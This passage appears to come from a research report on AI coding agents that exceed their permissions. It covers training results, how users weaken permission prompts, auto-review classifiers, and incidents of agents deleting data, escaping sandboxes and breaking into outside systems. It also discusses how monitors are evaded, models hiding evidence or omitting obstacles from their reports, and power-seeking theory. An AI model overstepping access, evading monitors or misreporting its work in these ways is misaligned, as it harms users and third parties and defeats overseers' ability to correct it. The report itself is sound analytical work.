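| The same, with least-privilege instructions | 41.2 | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| Correct tool selection on a general test | 81.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

The extra training reduced unnecessary privilege, and the model finished 533 of the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios, up from 514. Clear instructions helped the trained model more than the original one. But the model had to practise on similar tasks before its behaviour changed, and with ordinary instructions it still sought unnecessary privilege in more than a third of the scenarios.

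Restraint that a model learns in one kind of environment may therefore not carry over to another, and the same could be true of overstepping. A model that learns to take credentials on a few blocked programming tasks may do so mainly in programming, which would make the damage smaller than the mechanism suggests. Whether such a habit spreads to broader misbehaviour is a separate question, and results from a 4-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about much larger ones.

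### What small models and known limits leave untested

Both studies show that reinforcement learning can make agents use less privilege, but neither isolates the effect of rewarding completion alone. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same mixture of open and blocked tasks. One grader would check only the result, and the other would also check the agent's permission. The difference between the two copies on new tasks would show how much overstepping came from checking only the result. Tu and Tu compare their trained model with the original, and call for further tests of how much the privilege penalty contributed to the improvement.

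The models in these studies have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks are short. Tu and Tu allow at most 20 tool calls per attempt, and Yang and colleagues allow five turns. The OpenAI agent that got past its sandbox took an hour to find a way out. A small model working for a few minutes doesn't have time to find a route that its grader would miss, and it probably lacks the skill. These studies therefore barely test whether a penalty teaches agents to hide that they exceeded their permission.

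In both studies, people and AI models also decided before training began which tools carried high privilege, or how much authority each task needed. A grader without such a list must judge from an ordinary request what the user would have allowed, and it will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lenient. Tu and Tu acknowledge that some of the judgments in their envelopes may be wrong. They also generated their tasks from structured templates, and they do not claim that the results would hold in real code repositories or services.

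A developer of a large commercial agent would need such limits for a great many tasks, including jobs that last for days and change along the way. Writing a grader that only checks whether a program passes its tests is much easier. This difference in effort may explain why a developer would train on completion alone even if it knew how to do better. It also leaves the agent with more incentive to overstep on long, open-ended jobs, where its scope is hardest to write down.

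## Do customers reward agents that exceed permission?

Customers reward agents that work with broad access and few interruptions, but there is much less evidence that they reward agents for taking access nobody gave them. A user who switches off permission prompts makes overstepping easier but isn't asking for it, and may never learn that it happened.

Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and have an interest in showing that people want to leave them running.

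### How users avoid permission prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company does not say how it measured either number, so the rise might reflect a change in who uses the product or in what the software asks about. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole piece of work, a higher rate than for permission prompts.

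A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are routine and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic takes the 97% rate among Claude Code's users as a sign that many people approve by reflex. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and must ask before it acts outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that can answer these requests in the user's place. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. That is 99%, higher than the rate among Claude Code's users, although the two products ask about different actions.

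The settings people choose are better evidence of what they want. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks. One of the commands that starts this mode has "dangerously" in its name, so few people who use it can believe it is safe.

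Codex has a similar setting called Full Access. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch to it, or write rules that let too much through. Even inside OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python", which runs code that can do almost anything on a computer.

Customers are also giving agents longer jobs. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, Codex had about five times as many active users by the middle of 2026 as at the start of the year. Over the same months, requests for jobs with an estimated length of at least eight hours rose almost ten times over. An eight-hour job is hard to run if the agent asks for permission every few minutes, so the demand for long jobs is partly a demand for fewer permission prompts.

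### Whether people notice a dangerous request

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic permission classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

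The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is fairly strong evidence that a user's approval often does not amount to consent. Some of the approvals counted in the 97% must cover actions that the user would have refused after reading the request, so they can't count as customers endorsing whatever the agent did.

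The size of the gap is less certain. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may check commands more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result, though, because in Anthropic's March evaluation the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's employees.

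The classifier missed a somewhat larger share of the real oversteps in Anthropic's collection than of the planted commands. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier when the stakes are high.

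Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

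But users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual figure even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

### What customers get from automatic review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. File edits inside the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, the classifier uses the user's messages and the proposed action to decide whether the user authorized it. It does not read the agent's explanations, so they cannot affect the decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

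Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March, and the company opened it to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud provider still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By 12 November, that exception had ended and interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Organisations with special settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval, and any administrator can turn auto mode off.

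Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. This was not a controlled comparison. Programmers who already produced a lot may have adopted the mode first, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of useful work. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the gain would come from fewer interruptions, and auto mode's classifier is meant to stop the agent from going beyond the request.

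In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), three customers describe wanting fewer approval prompts while keeping some limits on what agents can do. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, disliked approving every action, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions entirely. Before auto mode existed, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou had begun building a tool that used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode across the business, but its platform engineering manager set it not to approve messages to other people.

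Chad Kunsman of Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, uses auto mode for most of his work but checks every action himself when the agent can affect live systems. He says users have to weigh the time saved against the mistakes an agent could make and "how catastrophic that would be".

Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are not a fair sample. Their preferences are still informative, because each pays for speed but refuses to give agents some kind of access. None of them describes an agent's unauthorized initiative as a benefit.

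As evidence that the classifier is useful, Anthropic also cites Gusto's finding that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with about 26 harmless reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so the blocks Gusto saw could be largely false alarms. Kunsman's experience is better evidence for Anthropic's view, since he found that the classifier stopped the agent when it was drifting from his request.

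Automatic review can still let oversteps through. For instance, once a user has let the agent read files outside the project, later reads of this kind run without review, so an agent that read a private finance file, as one did in AuthorizationBench, might not be blocked. Auto mode also discourages clarifying questions, and in AuthorizationBench such questions were associated with fewer oversteps.

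Some customers resist paying for the checks. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the reviewing agent accounted for a surprisingly large share of their usage and asked whether they could turn it off. Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's extra computation. If vendors charge for checks, a buyer could choose a product without them to save money, even if they don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions.

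### What customers did after GPT-5.6

In July 2026, shortly after GPT-5.6 Sol was released, several developers complained that it had deleted their files or data. Matt Shumer, founder of the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) also quotes Bruno Lemos, who said he had lost a whole production database and called the model unsafe. A third developer, Joey Kudish, had backups but wrote that the model "needs to be toned down".

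The complaints spread widely and had an effect. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI promised extra safeguards and began directing developers to safer permission settings. OpenAI also said, according to the article, that such deletions were extremely rare and should not happen even without the sandbox.

These cases are weaker evidence about exceeding permission than they first appear. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, said the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on Full Access and were running without the sandbox or automatic review. He said the model was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. If he is right, most of the affected customers had knowingly granted broad access, and the model deleted their files by accident.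 This explanation fits the case of Lemos's database less well, and that case may have had another cause. OpenAI also had a reason to prefer an explanation that pointed to the user's settings.

The available evidence does not show that many customers left. On 14 July, the day after Lemos's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that growth in the use of GPT-5.6 Sol was "insane" and might strain the company's computers. He gave no number, and use can grow rapidly even as some customers leave. It was also too early for firms to have changed suppliers. Shumer soon praised OpenAI's response, after its co-founder Greg Brockman phoned him and offered to help. Few ordinary customers could expect such a call, so his reaction is a poor guide to theirs.

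Customers could also have known about the risk before they bought. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that OpenAI had found the model slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents, also mentions OpenAI's earlier warnings, but an AI model wrote the entry's summary, so it adds little independent evidence about how many people lost data.

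A stronger test would follow a large group of customers after a publicised case of an agent exceeding its permissions, and count how many reduced their agents' access, changed supplier or did nothing. Individual complaints don't show which of these responses followed. A firm that tightens its settings but keeps paying the same developer punishes the behaviour only mildly, and competing developers gain no business.

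Some organisations do impose rules of this kind. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, and its list of permitted settings leaves out Full Access. The choice is significant because OpenAI knows the product well and sells Full Access to others. But the rule limits what any agent can reach, however well it behaves, so it doesn't reward developers whose agents respect permission without a sandbox.

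Anthropic, at least, seems to believe that security attracts customers. In its announcement of the new default, it advertised a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models succeeded in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex. Those attacks involve outside instructions rather than an agent's own initiative, so advertising the result is evidence of competition over security in general. The announcement includes no equally simple comparison of oversteps.

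### The buyer's calculation

A buyer who dislikes oversteps might still choose the agent that commits them, if it earns more than it costs. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, as in the earlier invented example where Agent B finished 150 tasks that Agent A reported as blocked. If a finished task is worth $50, the extra tasks are worth $7,500 a month. The monthly gain from choosing Agent B is

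gain = 150 × $50 − m × L × s

where m is the number of damaging incidents a month, L is the loss from each, and s is the share of that loss that the buyer both bears and notices. The table assumes one incident a month.

| Loss from the incident | Share the buyer bears and notices | Buyer's apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | All | $2,500 |
| $50,000 | All | −$42,500 |
| $50,000 | One tenth | $2,500 |

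In the last row, everyone together is still $42,500 worse off. The buyer continues with Agent B because the rest of the loss falls on somebody else or has not yet been discovered. Both were true when OpenAI's agent spent test tokens from a stranger's wallet. A colleague's deleted code or another organisation's private data could involve much larger losses of the same kind.

The calculation is sensitive to rare, expensive incidents. If each costs $50,000 and the buyer bears all of it, Agent B stops paying for itself once more than one in 1,000 of its extra tasks leads to an incident. If the buyer counts only a tenth of the loss, the limit rises to one in 100. At rates this low, buyers learn the risk slowly from experience.

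If Agent B causes one $50,000 incident every five months on average, its expected loss is $10,000 a month, more than its extra tasks are worth. But if incidents arrive at random, a one-month trial has an 82% chance of containing none, and a three-month trial has a 55% chance. Most buyers who ran a one-month trial would see only the 150 extra tasks and pick the wrong agent.

The $7,500 is probably too high, because when Agent A reports a block, a person can often grant the missing access and let it continue. If this costs $10 of staff time per task, Agent B saves the firm only $1,500 a month, and one $5,000 incident is enough to make it a bad choice. Some blocks also exist for good reason. A payment that still lacks a signature may be one the firm does not want to make, in which case the agent that completes it has caused a loss and recorded it as a success.

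An automatic reviewer can also leave the buyer better off if it stops seriously harmful oversteps more often than minor ones. Anthropic aims its classifier at actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. A buyer might then accept many small oversteps that save time, while the reviewer catches most of the seriously harmful ones. The buyer would be rewarding agents for exceeding permission in small ways, perhaps without realizing it.

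### Whether competition favours influence or trust

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition to favour AI systems that gain influence at people's expense (*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023). He argues that natural selection operates wherever systems compete and vary, so it could act on artificial agents. Species that behave selfishly towards other species usually have an advantage over those that don't, and agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans might likewise be better able to persist. He concludes that the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits, and that humanity could lose control of its future if such agents became more intelligent than people.

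*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. People chose to use the AI because it helped them, but they ended up with less control. An agent that takes extra access to finish a customer's work could spread in the same way. It would look more capable, customers would use it more, and developers would copy whatever made it successful.

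People who build and buy agents often expect customers to prefer agents that stay within their permissions, because a customer must trust an agent before giving it important work. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) makes this case for security testing, where a client hires someone to attack its systems within agreed limits and a single action outside them can breach the agreement. It argues that as agents approach the maximum scores on tests of raw hacking ability, the actual barrier to using them is whether they stay within scope.

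Caldwell and Harley's benchmark has 30 tasks in which the agent can reach the goal only by leaving the stated scope. They run each task with and without that limit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on keeping to the scope, so buyers may not have to choose between a capable agent and one that stays within its scope. However, this compares only two models from one developer, and they assert that scope is the barrier to adoption without measuring what buyers do.

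Much of the disagreement depends on what customers can see. A user notices an unwanted prompt immediately but may learn of an overstep months later or never. Customers therefore press developers much harder to remove interruptions than oversteps, even if they dislike the oversteps more. This supports Hendrycks's expectation when the buyer judges an agent only by its finished work, but the other view is stronger in fields like security testing, where a written limit and an injured client make an overstep hard to miss.

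Trust could also lead to the outcome that worries Hendrycks. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents like Codex will one day deserve the same permissions as employees. If customers rewarded only agents that never overstepped, they would give those agents more credentials, longer jobs and less supervision, and AI systems would gain influence because people chose to give it to them. The success of auto mode fits this pattern better than one in which customers reward agents for taking access they were refused.

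## What makes developers suppress the behaviour?

Developers have acted most firmly against agents that exceed their permissions when the agents disrupted the developer's own work or reached other organisations' systems. OpenAI has halted training twice and held back a model it had planned to sell. Most of the changes it made during its September halt limit what agents can reach. There is less evidence that newer models are less inclined to overstep.

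### Repairing the long-running model

OpenAI had not released the long-running model that spent an hour getting past its sandbox to publish its results, so there were no customers to complain. The company noticed the problems because it was monitoring a limited trial among its own staff, and it paused their access to the model.

OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen, since its existing tests had missed them. When the model improved on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in later use. This is better evidence than a good test score alone, because a test can measure something that rarely comes up in real work.

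The company also trained the model to remember its instructions on long runs, and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent's actions together bypass a limit. Many safeguards check one action at a time, so an agent can get around them through steps that each look acceptable, as the agent that disguised a credential did. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

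OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use. The safeguards had also done better in replays of the earlier incidents, but a model may not misbehave the same way in a replay, so the replays can't show that the monitor would have stopped every original incident.

OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. It says it did this without weakening them, but gives no figures for interruptions or missed misbehaviour. Apparently even employees who knew why the safeguards existed found them too intrusive, or OpenAI expected that they would.

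Fewer interruptions can also make a monitor more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 1,000 contains a real attempt to get past a limit. A monitor that catches it but also pauses 10% of harmless sessions produces about 100 false alarms for each real one, and users will soon learn to click "continue". If it pauses only 1%, there are about 10. But the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the monitor less sensitive, which lets more real attempts through. Without knowing how many real attempts the monitor misses, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the tuning improved oversight or weakened it for convenience.

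The new safeguards covered only one model's internal use. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in in July. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the evaluation in which the agents were working. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response.

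### Training pauses and a withheld release

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI halted development of its models twice within three months. The first halt followed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reported in August that the halt lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models OpenAI intended to release.

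The second halt began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

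ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It also said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a harder route may remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access for the resumed training.

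The eleven-day halt took up only about 3% of a year, but it was a real sacrifice because OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models internally, and its employees rely heavily on agents. The halt did not affect customers in the same way. On 29 September, while it was still in force, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that run on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presumably thought its released agents were less risky than its research models, or it would not have let them start running continuously that week.

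OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the behaviour itself was the reason. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said in late September that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. At the time, OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers, had put off its stock market listing until the following year and was raising money, so an embarrassing release might have cost it more than a delay.

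The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime it sold smaller models from the 6.1 family, including one called Terra. The new model still had one of the faults that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, more often leave out the obstacles they met when they describe their work. OpenAI says it is investigating why. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, but a buyer cannot tell how bad a model has to be before OpenAI withholds it.

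Some of the costs continue after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's Astra agent uses tools, at "significant compute cost". The company also built Control Room, a central system that watches agents' tasks and can stop them, before it widened its staff's use of GPT-6.2. These measures may be better evidence of a developer's commitment than a pause, because the developer pays for them on every task and could quietly drop them to save money.

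Other developers have also accepted disruption to their work for the sake of restraint. After its own incidents, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced their break-ins to test environments that had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet. That suggests fixing the environments, but it does not explain why a model with internet access went on to enter a real company's systems.

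### Regulators, lawsuits and liability

OpenAI made these decisions before any regulator had publicly forced it to. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). By then OpenAI had halted training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The inquiry may still have had some influence. A person familiar with it told The New York Times that the FTC took its first steps before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so the companies could have known about the inquiry well before their customers did.

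The Times' account in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which could include harm to consumers from rogue AI systems and misleading the public about what a product can do. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency later demanded marketing materials and documents about incidents and safeguards. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the subpoenas became public.

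The FTC's demand for marketing materials matters for agents that exceed their permissions because a developer that advertises a model as safe to trust with more work, as OpenAI did with Astra, may have to show that its own tests supported the claim. This gives the developer a reason to make the claim true, but also a reason to test or publish less, because its own records of its agents' oversteps would be the best evidence against it. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*, a Romanian article that draws on Reuters, lists the evaluator METR among the organisations the inquiry covers. If outside evaluators also face legal demands, some may become less willing to examine incidents, though the FTC may only want METR's evidence.

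It is not settled who is liable when an agent does something nobody authorized. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should answer for harm their products cause, and he treats agents as tools rather than people. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This comparison helps rule out the excuse that the agent decided for itself, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the developer or the user is liable, because an agent that exceeds its permissions has done something nobody told it to do.

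The developer's responsibility is clearest when it was also the user. Most of the confirmed break-ins happened in research runs or evaluations that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta set up, and Ferguson has warned that developers whose agents cause attacks during security tests could be responsible for the damage. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and each might have a claim, although many probably lost little.

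Liability is harder to assign when a customer runs the agent. Suppose a firm asks an agent to repair its accounting system, and the agent uses a supplier's credential. The supplier could blame the firm for running the agent with so much access, or the developer for selling an agent that uses whatever access it finds. If the law makes the firm bear the loss, buyers have a strong reason to prefer agents that respect limits, which puts pressure on developers through sales. Making the developer liable puts direct pressure on it but gives the firm less reason to restrict the agent's access. Dividing the loss would keep some pressure on both. Mediafax reports that Anthropic's stock market listing documents warn of significant legal risks from agents that are hard to anticipate, so the company expects at least some of these losses to reach it.

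New legislation has added little pressure in the United States. President Trump said in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", and pointed to the Department of Justice and other enforcement agencies as the means of control. A White House meeting on 29 September produced a voluntary pledge to build safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. That pledge would not cover an agent that reads the wrong finance file or deletes a colleague's code. Restraining developers therefore depends mostly on existing law, which is usually enforced after the damage is done.

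### Whether newer models overstep less

By OpenAI's own measurements, its newer models exceed permission less than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although the improvement has not been steady. OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 adds no evidence on this. It changed the versions in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but left the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work, where agents act for users. OpenAI's report on the update covers topics such as harmful content, health advice and hacking ability, but includes no test of whether the model stays within its scope.

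GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first large improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags also cover misbehaviour other than exceeding permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%.

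This result is more relevant than an average over easy tasks, because it comes from the kind of blocked task where overstepping helps. But a model that scores 0% over 100 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which tests it had built after training, and to warn that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The caution is sensible, since the training that worked on Tu and Tu's own tasks hardly changed their model's behaviour on another benchmark.

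Astra's high safety score on DEPUTYBENCH gives the improvement some independent support, although the model was also overcautious on that benchmark's legitimate tasks.

The table summarises what OpenAI has said about its recent models.

| Model (2026) | Staying within scope | Openness about its work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Overstepped more often than GPT-5.5 | Misstated completed work less often in ChatGPT |
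| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (withheld) | Not good enough to release | Not good enough to release |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (October) | Better than GPT-5.6 Terra | More honest about obstacles |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Omits known obstacles more often |

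The Terra comparison comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), which repeats OpenAI's claims without figures. The baseline is the older Terra, which OpenAI had released before the summer's incidents became public, so it is a fairly low bar. The GPT-6.2 results come from thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's system card at length. He thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the model's growing ability makes the tests more misleading and the problem harder. He may be right, but the scores alone can't show it, since a model that overstepped at the same rate while doing longer and harder jobs might also count as holding steady.

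GPT-6.1 Astra's failure may be the most useful entry in the table. The model came within weeks of another from the same developer that had scored 0% on the test for overstepping, yet it still fell short on scope. Better behaviour in one model evidently doesn't carry over automatically to the next, so developers have to keep checking for it.

### Removing the tendency, blocking it or hiding it

METR raises the main objection to reading these results as progress. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw plenty of open misbehaviour, including cheating, and found this mildly reassuring. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these problems, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. A later model that showed much less misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

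METR had this concern partly because, in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, one copy of the model tried to get another to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason extensively about the test it was taking. It credits OpenAI with not training directly against the model's chain of thought, since a model punished for revealing bad intentions may only learn to hide them.

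A developer that responds to oversteps can end up doing one of three things, and only two of them reduce the harm. It can remove the tendency, so that the agent makes fewer attempts. It can block the effects with a sandbox or narrower credentials, so that attempts fail. Or it can train the agent, without meaning to, to hide its attempts. Let a be the number of attempts in 1,000 tasks, s the share that access limits stop, and d the share that the monitor detects. Then

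recorded attempts = a × d

attempts that take effect = a × (1 − s)

The table uses invented numbers, starting with 20 attempts, of which access limits stop half and the monitor detects 90%.

| Change | Attempts | Recorded | Take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Training removes half of the tendency | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Access limits stop 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| The agent hides half of what the monitor used to detect | 20 | 9 | 10 |

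Developers can halve the number of recorded cases by halving the tendency or by hiding half of the evidence, but hiding evidence does not reduce the harm. Astra's flags also fell by about half. Some of that fall could come from weaker detection, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. These tests show only that it can do so when told, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. The ability is harder to dismiss, though, because OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better in some tests.

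The simplest explanation for much of Astra's improvement is still that training really removed the behaviour. OpenAI changed how it graded behaviour during reinforcement learning, and earlier studies on small models found that such changes can reduce excess privilege. METR's argument means that a fall in recorded incidents is weak evidence of improvement until someone measures how well the monitor detects them, not that every improvement is suspicious.

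One way to tell whether the tendency has been removed or is only being blocked is to run the model in a sealed copy of its environment with the blocking safeguards off. If the attempts come back, the safeguards were stopping them and the tendency remains. OpenAI ran a similar test based on the Hugging Face incident, and the result suggests that the tendency was removed for that kind of task.

Another is to measure d directly, by planting known oversteps in real trajectories and counting how many the monitor finds. If it finds 45% of them and has recorded 9 real oversteps, the true number is about 20. Planted oversteps may be easier to spot than ones an agent tries to conceal, so this method would tend to overstate d.

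Records that the agent cannot influence, such as another organisation's server logs or a list of every use of a credential, are better still because they do not depend on what the agent writes about itself. Transluce found OpenAI's attempted break-ins in public web traffic. If the number of internal flags at a developer fell but the number of such traces did not, the agents would probably be hiding more.

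Comparing the agent's final report with the full trajectory takes little effort and does not require interpreting its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra looks worse than its predecessor on this measure because its reports omit known obstacles more often. The omissions may only be poor summarising, but they could also hide that the agent overstepped its permissions.

Tests become less useful if the model can recognise them, and OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A developer can partly correct for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in real work. If the model oversteps more often in real work than the tests predicted, it may be behaving well only when it suspects a test, or the tests may have been too easy.

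METR writes that ordinary pre-release testing cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR has had some of this access. In October, it and Redwood Research published a pilot review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers have not verified the fixes. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR cautions against treating as formal oversight.

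## Is this the power-seeking that theory predicts?

Power-seeking means acquiring access, resources or influence because they help with many possible goals. An agent that uses a stranger's credential gains some access, so most oversteps are power-seeking in a loose sense. The theory makes the stronger claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it is useful for nearly all of those goals. The behavior researchers have observed so far looks more like agents trying to finish the task they were given, though few tests could have detected a broader tendency to seek power.

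### Why different goals could lead to the same means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to have "drives" to protect itself, prevent changes to its goals and acquire resources, unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, the sand-counting agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could no longer count.

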